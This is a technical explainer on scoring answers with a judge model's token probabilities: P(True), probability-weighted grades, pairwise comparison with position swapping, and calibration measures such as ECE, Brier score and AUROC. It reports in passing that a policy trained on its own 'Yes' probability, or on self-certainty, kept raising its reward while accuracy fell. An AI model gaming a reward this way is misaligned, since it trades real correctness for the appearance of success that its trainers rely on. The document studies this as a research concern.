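# Using a language model's truth judgments to rank answers and to reward training

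## Asking a model whether an answer is true, and using the probability

Researchers can ask a language model whether an answer to a question is true, and use the probability it assigns to the word "True" as a score for that answer. They use such scores to pick the best of several answers, to grade answers and to train models. The scores are attractive because they don't require an answer key. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out that human labels are expensive, and that reliable ones are hard to get once models match human experts in a field.

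A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary. Normally the program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. To get a truth score, the program instead stops where "True" or "False" would come next and reads the probabilities of those tokens.

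### The prompt and the arithmetic

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls this probability P(True). Here is one of its prompts, about the third president of the United States, with the purpose of each line beside it.

| Line of the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Question: Who was the third president of the United States?" | The original question |
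| "Here are some brainstormed ideas:" James Monroe; Thomas Jefferson; John Adams; Thomas Jefferson; George Washington | Five sampled answers, for comparison |
| "Possible Answer: James Monroe" | The one answer under judgment |
| "Is the possible answer:" (A) True, (B) False | The two verdicts on offer |
| "The possible answer is:" | The place where the program reads the next probabilities |

Monroe was the fifth president, so the right continuation is "(B)", for false. A simpler version of the prompt leaves out the brainstormed answers. Both versions label the verdicts with letters, and P(True) is the probability of the label "(A)", for true.

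Other wordings also work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ask "Is the answer correct?" and use the probability of "Yes". The robotics paper *TOPReward* (2026) applies the idea to video. It gives a model that accepts both images and text footage of a robot, along with the statement that the robot completes a certain task, and uses the probability of "True" as the score. The paper uses "True" because, of the several words compared, it separated successes from failures most clearly.

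Now suppose that the logit for "True" is 1.0 higher than the logit for "False". If only these two tokens count, softmax reduces to

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{e^{\ell_T}}{e^{\ell_T}+e^{\ell_F}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_T-\ell_F)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.0}}\approx 0.73$$

where $\ell_T$ and $\ell_F$ are the two logits. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a gap of 2.0 gives 0.88, and a gap of −1.0 gives 0.27. Adding the same amount to both logits changes nothing.

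P(True) can be calculated with or without the condition "if only these two tokens count". Suppose a model puts 0.57 on "True", 0.21 on "False" and the remaining 0.22 on other tokens, such as "Probably" or a line break. P(True) is then 0.57 without the condition and 0.73 with it, because the condition means dividing 0.57 by 0.78, the sum for the two verdicts. Kadavath and colleagues describe evaluating the probabilities of the two labels and don't mention dividing by their sum. Comparing P(True) figures across papers requires knowing which calculation each paper used.

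### One set of answers, three uses

Suppose a model has written four answers to the question about the third president. The logit gaps below are made up, and the other values are calculated from them.

| Answer | Logit gap | P(True) | P(True) minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | 1.0 | 0.73 | +0.28 |
| James Monroe | −0.4 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| John Adams | −1.0 | 0.27 | −0.18 |
| James Monroe | −0.4 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

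The model that gives these verdicts is called the judge. It may be the model that wrote the answers or a different one. P(True) is one kind of verifier score, which is any number that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) catalogues dozens of ways to build verifiers. Many of them require training a separate model, whereas P(True) requires only a prompt.

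In best-of-n selection, the program samples *n* answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. Here *n* is four and the program returns Jefferson. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every number in the P(True) column would not change the choice.

Grading is more demanding than ranking because each answer's mark has to be meaningful on its own. A 0.73 on this question should mean the same as a 0.73 on the next one. This requires calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency of correct answers. A score can order answers perfectly without being calibrated. With a pass mark of 0.5, which Kadavath and colleagues also use, Jefferson passes and the other three answers fail. For an essay or a translation, where true and false are too coarse, the judge can choose a grade from 1 to 5, and the program reads the probabilities of the grade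 tokens.

The third use is reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback. The policy is the model that writes the answers, seen as the thing that training changes. The reward is a number that the policy receives for each answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats question answering as a one-step problem of this kind: a question $x$ comes in, the policy $\pi$ writes an answer $y$, and training adjusts the policy's weights so as to raise the expected reward,

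$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The reward is usually 1 if the model's answer matches a known correct one and 0 otherwise. Using P(True) as the reward instead removes the need for a known answer.

Group-relative methods, which are common in this work, measure an answer's reward only relative to the average for the same question. In the table, that average is 0.45, so training would make Jefferson more probable and the other answers less probable, with Adams falling most. Rentschler and Roberts train this way but use the logarithm of the probability, which penalises low scores more heavily. Their judge is sometimes a fixed model and sometimes the current policy, in which case the judge changes during training.

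A judge's error can do much more harm in training than in ranking. If the judge wrongly ranks Monroe first in best-of-n, one user gets one wrong answer. In training, the same error makes the policy more likely to write similar answers, which the judge can then reward again.

### Four signals that involve no verdict

Researchers also use "confidence" for several other numbers obtained from a language model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that these numbers describe different things and may rank answers differently. Four of them often appear alongside P(True), and none of the four involves asking the model whether the answer is true.

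The probability of the answer's own wording is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each no greater than one, so long answers score low merely for being long. Researchers therefore often use the average log-probability per token. With either measure, a high value means that the model was likely to write the text, which is only some evidence that the text is right. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) scored responses to a set of mathematics problems by perplexity, which orders them exactly as the average log-probability does. The score disproportionately favoured responses that contained no answer.

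Kang and colleagues propose self-certainty instead. It measures how far the model's next-token distributions, while it writes the answer, are from uniform:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)=-\frac{1}{|y|\,V}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p(j\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $U$ is the uniform distribution over it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With a toy vocabulary of two tokens, a 50/50 split scores 0 and a 90/10 split scores 0.51, whichever token the program then draws. Self-certainty takes less computation than P(True) because the distributions already exist once the model has written its answer, whereas P(True) needs a further prompt for every candidate. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses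 self-certainty as the only training reward. However, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) points out that a model can write a falsehood with sharply peaked distributions, and reports that the reward can keep rising during training when accuracy does not.

Majority voting ignores token probabilities altogether. The program extracts the final answer from each of *n* samples and counts:

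$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=a],\qquad r(x,y_i)=\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=\hat a]$$

In the table, Monroe wins with two votes out of four. Used as a reward, the vote would give 1 to both Monroe answers and 0 to Jefferson, the reverse of what P(True) recommends. This example is contrived to favor P(True), and voting is a serious alternative. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the AIME 2024 questions without their answers, using the vote over 64 samples per question to set the reward. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. But voting needs final answers that a program can match, so it is of little use for essays. And if the model's most common answer is wrong, voting treats it as correct.

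Voting and P(True) are also less distinct than the formulas suggest. In the brainstormed version of the prompt, the judge's input includes five sampled answers, two of which are Jefferson, so the verdict can partly reflect how often each answer was sampled.

The likelihood of a known reference answer is the easiest of the four to mistake for self-judgment. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, let the policy write its reasoning $z$, remove the answer it reached, and insert the reference answer $y^*$ from the training data. The reward is the average probability that the policy gives to the reference tokens at that point:

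$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}p(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})$$

Yu and colleagues chose the average because a product is too sensitive to one unlikely token. If a three-token reference has probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 increases the length-normalised product from 0.18 to 0.32, but the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They then subtract the score the reference gets without any reasoning before it, so that easy answers earn no credit. All the probabilities come from the policy, so they describe the reward as the model's own evaluation of its reasoning. The reward still requires someone to supply the right answer, whereas P(True) is meant to work without one.

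### Why a question about truth looked better than the wording

Asking a model whether an answer is true seems designed to avoid a problem with using the probability of the answer's wording. A model spreads its probability over every string it could write, and one correct answer usually has many wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but "Bathtub" is also correct and far more common, so it takes probability that "Whirlpool bath" would need to rank first. In another example, the language model GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America and puts more probability on "USA" than on "Canada". When "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability, even though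 the two names mean the same country.

Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability by its probability after a neutral lead-in that omits the question, which cancels much of the penalty for rare wording. For the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 percent, but lowered it on the easy part of ARC, another science set, from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. So wording can distort the ranking badly, but correcting for it doesn't always help. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the probability lost to unlisted wordings cannot change the model's choice when its total is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

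P(True) uses the probability of a label instead of the probability of the answer's wording. "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" are three strings with different probabilities, but each can go into the prompt as the possible answer, and the model chooses between the same two labels each time. A rare phrasing therefore no longer competes with a common one for probability. Kadavath and colleagues listed answer options explicitly because they would not expect calibrated probabilities over free wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

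A model asked whether an answer is true is still predicting text. P(True) is the probability of a next token, learned largely from what people write, and Kadavath and colleagues concede that their analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say. A popular misconception could get a high P(True) for the same reason that it gets a high wording probability. The case for the method is therefore empirical and depends on the answers to two questions.

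Using a model's probability that an answer is true as a score raises two questions. The first is whether the scores rank answers well, especially answers to the same question, since best-of-n chooses among those. The second is whether the ranking stays accurate under optimization, either by searching through very many candidates or by training with the score as the reward. There is reason to worry about the second. When Rentschler and Roberts rewarded a model with its own "Yes" probability on grade-school mathematics, its accuracy rose from roughly 30 percent to over 90. When they kept training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise.

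## Reading a grade from a judge's token probabilities

When a judge grades an answer from 1 to 5, the obvious way to read its verdict is to take the likeliest grade. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, proposed the probability-weighted score instead, which averages the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k k\,p(k)$$

Suppose a judge grades two answers and the program reads these probabilities:

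| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Likeliest grade | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

A's average is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. The most likely grade is 4 for both answers, so they tie if ranked by that grade. A's average is half a grade higher than B's because the judge puts more of its remaining probability on 5 for A and on 3 for B. If the only grades are 0 for "False" and 1 for "True", the formula gives P(True).

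As with P(True), some probability usually falls on tokens that aren't verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides each grade's probability by the sum over all the grades, a step missing from the formula in *G-Eval*. Without this step, answer A would score 3.57 and drop below B if only 85 percent of the probability for A fell on grades, in the same proportions.

In G-Eval, the prompt describes the task and gives a criterion such as coherence, along with evaluation steps that the model wrote beforehand from that criterion. It ends with the article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score. Liu and colleagues saw two problems with using the grade the model writes in the blank. One grade, such as 3 on a five-point scale, is often much more common than the others. Models also mostly write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many summaries tie.

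Liu and colleagues tested probability weighting on SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the judge and humans rank the summaries in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. Weighting raised the average correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. On Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that counts pairs in the same or opposite order, weighting lowered GPT-4's score from 0.446 to 0.418. They attribute the drop to ties, since a tied pair counts neither for nor against the judge. That is plausible, but then the only evidence here for weighting GPT-4's grades is a gain of 0.012 in Spearman correlation.

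Averaging also can't correct a judge whose whole distribution is shifted too high or too low. On average, GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones, even among pairs where human judges had preferred the human-written summary. Those judges barely agreed with each other, so this is weak evidence of bias. Liu and colleagues still warn that a model trained on such scores could overfit to its own criteria.

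The method remains in use. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to grade responses from 0 to 100 on how well they respect human values. If the judge gives the grade 30 a probability of 60 percent and the grade 40 a probability of 40 percent, the response scores the weighted average, 34.

### How much the average gains

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the average much more widely. They compared the mean of the judge's distribution with its mode, the most likely grade. Their judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which is specialised for grading.

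Each test item consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. RewardBench has 2,985 items covering chat, safety and reasoning. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, keeping the 1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. A model judge earns one point for picking the preferred response, half a point for a tie and nothing for picking the rejected response.

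In pointwise judging, the judge grades each response separately, here from 1 to 9, and the higher grade wins. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, in percent, with and without a short written explanation before the grade:

| Judge | Mode, with explanation | Mean, with explanation | Mode, grade only | Mean, grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
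| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

The mean beats the mode in every row, by 4 points for GPT-4o and by 7 to 9 for the small judges when they give only a grade. Across all judges, test sets and ways of asking for pointwise and pairwise verdicts, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Nearly all of the pointwise gain comes from breaking ties. Without an explanation, Llama's likeliest grades tied on 35 percent of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean was 69 percent accurate. Replacing half a point with 0.69 on 35 percent of the pairs is worth about 6.7 points, against an observed gain of 7.1. Where the modes differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. (Ties are a nuisance in best-of-n too, where several candidates can share the top grade.)

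A finer scale is a simpler remedy, but it leaves many ties. When Wang and colleagues moved from 9 grades to 99, the mode still tied on 20 percent of pairs for GPT-4o and 24 percent for Llama. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole grade produced ties on only 3 and 7 percent.

They also tried other ways of comparing two distributions. The median and the first percentile both give whole grades, as does the rounded mean, and all three would leave answers A and B tied. Three other statistics do separate them:

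- The risk-averse mean subtracts a penalty for probability below the average. It gives A 3.8 and B 3.3.
- The probability of superiority imagines drawing one grade for each answer. A's is higher with probability 0.495 and lower with probability 0.095, which leaves A ahead by 0.40.
- The quantile comparison lines up the two distributions from lowest to highest and measures how often A's grade is above B's.

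On RewardBench these three did about as well as the mean. With Llama, the risk-averse mean reached 79.9 percent, the plain mean 79.3, the quantile comparison 79.0 and the probability of superiority 78.9. The whole-grade statistics ranged from 72.2 for the mode to 76.0 for the first percentile. Using a score that can fall between grades therefore mattered more than which of those scores was used.

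The mean's advantage over the mode is narrower in listwise judging, where GPT-4o sees all the responses at once and writes them out in order. At each place in the list, the program reads the probability of every response's label, which shows how close the runners-up were. When GPT-4o wrote the list directly, the mean scored 86.4 percent against the mode's 86.1 on one dataset, but 69.4 against 69.9 and 85.9 against 86.8 on two others. The mean had a lower squared error on all three, so the preferences it produced were closer to the datasets' labels, even though it was no better at picking the winner.

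### Reasoning before the verdict

In the table above, the mean was more accurate for all four judges when they graded without first writing an explanation. Dropping the explanation improved accuracy by 6.5 points on average for the mean but only 1.4 for the mode, and it made the mode less accurate for GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to sharpening. Once the judge has written "the response contains a serious error", a low grade is almost certain to follow, and the doubt that existed before that sentence no longer appears in the probabilities. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation of the grade fell from about 0.8 of a grade to 0.3 when an explanation came first. The mean of such a narrow distribution is close to its mode, so there is less to gain from computing it. (The evaluation steps in G-Eval don't have this effect to the same degree, since they describe how to grade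 in general and commit the judge to nothing about the summary at hand.)

Reasoning did help when the small judges had to name the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent on MT-Bench, far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The experiment also used only one prompt for each setting. It tested judges released in 2024 and asked them for only brief explanations, so it provides little evidence about models trained to reason at length.

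There is a way to keep the reasoning and recover the doubt. The probability after one written chain of reasoning $z$ is conditional on that chain, and another chain might have led elsewhere. The repair is to sample $m$ chains and average the verdict probabilities:

$$p(v\mid x,y)\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p(v\mid x,y,z_i)$$

Suppose seven of ten reasoning chains conclude that an answer is correct and end with a P(True) of 0.98, while the other three find an error and end with 0.03. Any single chain gives a score near 1 or near 0. The average, 0.695, describes the judge much better because it reflects the seven-to-three split. The same averaging can be used with verifiers trained to reason before outputting "Yes".

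Scoring 16 candidates with 32 chains of 300 tokens each means generating about 154,000 tokens, whereas P(True) without reasoning needs one next-token reading per candidate. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many chains, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every chain makes. Wang and colleagues did not test the repair, so their results don't show how much of the lost accuracy it would recover.

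### Asking which of two answers is better

A judge can also compare two answers directly. The prompt shows both, labelled A and B, and the program reads the probability of each label. The difficulty is position bias, a tendency to favor whichever answer comes first, or second, regardless of content. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and average:

$$\bar p=\tfrac12\,(p_{\text{forward}}+p_{\text{reverse}})$$

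Suppose a judge gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Picking a winner from each order produces a tie, because each answer wins once. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.65, so this answer wins because the judge preferred it more strongly in the first order than it preferred the other answer in the second. Wang and colleagues had Llama reason and then choose between "better", "equal" and "worse". Averaging the distributions from the two orders before taking the most likely verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7 to 73.1 percent.

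Whether comparing answers works better than grading them separately depends on the judge. Without reasoning, GPT-4o scored 90.5 percent on RewardBench by comparing and 88.0 percent by grading. Llama did better by grading, scoring 79.3 percent against 68.6 percent by comparing.

Comparison also gets expensive quickly. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, or 240 calls in both orders. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, combine a subset of the comparisons into one ranking. Their starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank tennis players from match results. Each answer $i$ gets a hidden score $s_i$, and the chance that it beats answer $j$ is $\sigma(s_i-s_j)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. A "soft" version uses the judge's probability $p_{ij}$ in place of a win or a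 loss, and picks the scores that maximise

$$\prod_{(i,j)}\sigma(s_i-s_j)^{\,p_{ij}}\,\big(1-\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big)^{1-p_{ij}}$$

If the judge picks A over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.6, the fitted gaps are 0.85 and 0.41. They add up to 1.25, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.78, even though the judge never compared that pair. The model can also include a constant "home advantage" for one position, as an alternative to judging every pair in both orders.

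The program can then choose which pair the judge compares next. After each round, it estimates how uncertain the scores are and picks the pair whose current order is most likely to be wrong. Fathullah and Gales tried this on the coherence ratings in SummEval, with the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 as judge. Their method needed about 28 comparisons to reach 90 percent of the rank correlation that all 240 gave. An earlier rule, which picks the comparison expected to reduce overall uncertainty most, needed about 83.

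Fathullah and Gales still found a use for separate grades. They added them to the comparison model as bell curves, each centred on the probability-weighted score and as wide as the judge's distribution. This raised Flan-T5's average correlation with human ratings from 0.423 to 0.432, but required 16 extra calls per article. The gain was small, though changing the comparison model's mathematical form made almost no difference. More worryingly, the correlation often fell as the program added the last comparisons. They attribute this to the judge's overconfident probabilities, which the model treats as accurate.

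### Using both orders to decide when to trust the judge

Disagreement between the two orders is itself a warning. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn it into a measure of uncertainty by taking the entropy of the averaged probability:

$$s=-\big[\bar p\ln\bar p+(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big]$$

The entropy is highest, at 0.69, when $\bar p$ is 0.5. A judge that gives 0.9 in both orders has an entropy of 0.33. A judge that gives 0.9 in the first order and 0.4 in the second has an entropy of 0.65, nearly the maximum, although its first verdict looked just as confident.

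Badshah and colleagues tested this on human preferences from three benchmarks, with four open judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how well each signal separates right verdicts from wrong ones by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing. For the 14-billion-parameter judge Qwen2.5-14B on RewardBench:

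| Confidence signal | Accuracy of the verdicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from one order | 0.850 | 0.739 |
| Whether the two orders agree | 0.874 | 0.704 |
| Entropy of the averaged probability | 0.874 | 0.809 |

The last two methods pick the same winners, so the difference between 0.704 and 0.809 comes from keeping the probabilities instead of counting votes. This judge is the method's best case. With Llama-3.1-70B, the method improved AUROC over a single order by less than 0.01 on all three benchmarks. The confidence numbers that judges stated when asked were no better than chance, with AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 throughout.

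SCOPE then uses the score to decide which verdicts to accept. The user sets a maximum error rate, say 10 percent, and supplies pairs with known human preferences. The program picks the loosest entropy threshold at which the number of errors is at least one below 10 percent of the number of accepted pairs. With 100 accepted pairs, at most 9 errors are allowed. The margin of one accounts for the next, unseen pair.

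Without a threshold, the judges were wrong on 22 to 27 percent of MT-Bench pairs. With SCOPE the error rate stayed just under 10 percent, but the 7-billion-parameter judge could decide only 25 percent of the pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B 54 percent. On the easier RewardBench, a 32-billion-parameter judge could decide 98 percent. The guarantee covers the average error rate and holds only if new pairs resemble the labelled ones. SCOPE also requires some of the human labelling that model verdicts were meant to avoid, since each calibration set in these experiments had about 1,000 human-labelled pairs.

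### Where the readings go wrong

All of these methods need token probabilities, which a provider may not reveal. GPT-4's weren't available when Liu and colleagues used it, so they sampled 20 grades per summary and counted how often each grade appeared. This works but adds noise. For answer A in the first table, an average of 20 sampled grades would typically be off by 0.13, enough to hide a small difference between two answers.

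Other interfaces return only part of the distribution. OpenAI's returned only the 20 most likely tokens when Wang and colleagues ran their tests. When GPT-4o chose among 99 grades without reasoning first, the grades among those 20 tokens held only about 88 to 90 percent of its probability on average, and the rest was lost. Models also favor round numbers on large scales, so a scale from 0 to 100 offers much less resolution than it appears to. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before choosing among 99 grades, it gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 and their immediate neighbors 0.002.

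A grade may also take more than one token. If a tokenizer splits "10" into "1" and "0", the probability of "1" as the next token covers both grade 1 and grade 10. Suppose a judge gives grade 9 a probability of 0.7 and grade 10 a probability of 0.3. The correct average is 9.3, but a program that treats the "1" as a grade of 1 reports 6.6. The probability of grade 10 is the probability of "1" times the probability of "0" given "1", which requires a second reading of the judge's token probabilities. Using grades from 1 to 9 avoids the problem.

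When the judge writes freely, the program must also find the token that holds the grade. When the prompt didn't specify a format, Wang and colleagues used the last position where grades had more than half of the total probability. If no position met that threshold, they recorded the lowest grade, so a formatting failure looked the same as an answer that deserved the lowest grade.

Finally, the average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Suppose one answer is certain to get a 4, while another gets a 3 with probability 0.45 and a 5 with probability 0.55. The second has the higher average, 4.1 against 4.0. But if a 4 is almost as good as a 5 and should count as 4.5, the first has the higher average, 4.5 against 4.1. The spacing can't change the order of answers A and B, because A is more likely than B to get at least a 4 and more likely to get a 5. When the spacing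 is in doubt, answers can be compared by the probability of superiority, which uses only the order of the grades. In the pointwise tests with GPT-4o and Llama, it was at most 0.7 points less accurate than the mean.

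## Why calibration and ranking are different properties

A score can rank answers correctly without being calibrated, and a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

### Three measures on ten answers

A score $s$ is calibrated if, among all the answers that get the score $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid s=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p$$

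Suppose a judge scores ten answers to ten different questions.

| P(True) | Answers | Correct | Fraction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both scores are too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures by how much. The program sorts the answers into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap in each bin between the average score $\bar s_b$ and the fraction correct $\bar y_b$. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

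$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar s_b-\bar y_b\big|$$

Here that is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A calibrated score has an ECE of zero.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(s_i-y_i)^2$$

A correct answer with a score of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.64. The ten answers average 0.225, barely better than the 0.24 a judge would get by giving every answer 0.4, the overall fraction correct.

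AUROC, which earlier measured how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, can also measure how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. It compares each of the $n_+$ correct answers with each of the $n_-$ wrong ones, and counts a tie as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

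The four correct and six wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 12, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC rather than ECE or the Brier score, because models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but still ranks answers in roughly the right order.

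ECE responds only to the scale and AUROC only to the order, but the Brier score responds to both. For groups $k$ of answers that share a score, it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(s_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the calibration error. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between the groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are correct. For the ten answers, reliability is 0.025, resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.24.

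Two scores can look the same on ECE and differ greatly in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence that a model states in words, agreement among its sampled answers, and a reading of its internal state. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, but agreement among answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. (The comparison is loose, since the three signals covered different sets of questions.)

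### Changing the scale without changing the order

Applying any strictly increasing function $g$ to the scores leaves the best-of-n choice as it was:

$$\arg\max_i\,g(s_i)=\arg\max_i\,s_i$$

Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge scores answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2, each a quarter of the time. Cubing the scores changes them to 0.73, 0.34, 0.13 and 0.01. This keeps their order, so best-of-n choices and AUROC stay the same. But answers that now score 0.13 are still correct half the time, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.27.

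Best-of-n picks the same answers even if a different increasing function is applied to the scores on each question. For example, adding 0.3 to every score on one question and subtracting 0.3 from every score on the next doesn't change which answer is chosen for either. It does change how answers to different questions rank against each other, and so changes overall AUROC.

Recalibration usually fits an increasing function to labelled answers so that the scores match the observed accuracy. This can correct a bad scale, but it can't improve best-of-n selection because it keeps the answers in the same order. At most, it creates ties. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a step function, which can give two different scores the same value.

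### Two opposite cases

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of the time correctly on the easy half of a question set and 10 percent of the time correctly on the hard half. A "difficulty score" gives every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.1. The score is perfectly calibrated because these are the true rates of correct answers.

Overall AUROC is also high. A random correct answer comes from an easy question with probability 0.9, and a random wrong answer comes from a hard one with probability 0.9. The correct answer therefore scores higher with probability 0.81 and ties with probability 0.18. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. But all answers to the same question have the same score, so best-of-n selection among them is random.

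A "squeezed score" gives every correct answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98. Half of all answers are wrong, so the score is badly calibrated, but the highest-scoring answer is always correct if any of the candidates is.

| | Difficulty score | Squeezed score |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.485 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Overall AUROC | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| AUROC within a question | 0.50 | 1.00 |
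| Accuracy of best-of-4 | 50% | 67% |

The last row assumes that the four answers are independent. Even a perfect selector reaches only 67 percent, because about two thirds of the hard questions have no correct answer among the four. The difficulty score has a much better Brier score than the squeezed score, but it is useless for selection. With a few labelled answers, a program could learn to read the squeezed score's 0.99 as 1 and its 0.98 as 0, which would make that score perfect on every measure. Relabelling the difficulty score's values would not make it useful for selection.

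Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use a version of the difficulty score to argue that the standard measures don't measure the right thing. They propose measuring ranking within questions, meaning how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question. They tested four signals on nine open models and four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions, using each signal to weight the votes in majority voting. The last column shows how many fewer samples the weighted vote needed, at ten samples per question, to match plain voting.

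| Signal | ECE after rescaling | Correct answer scores higher | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of 0 or 1, in words | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Grade from 0 to 100, in words | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

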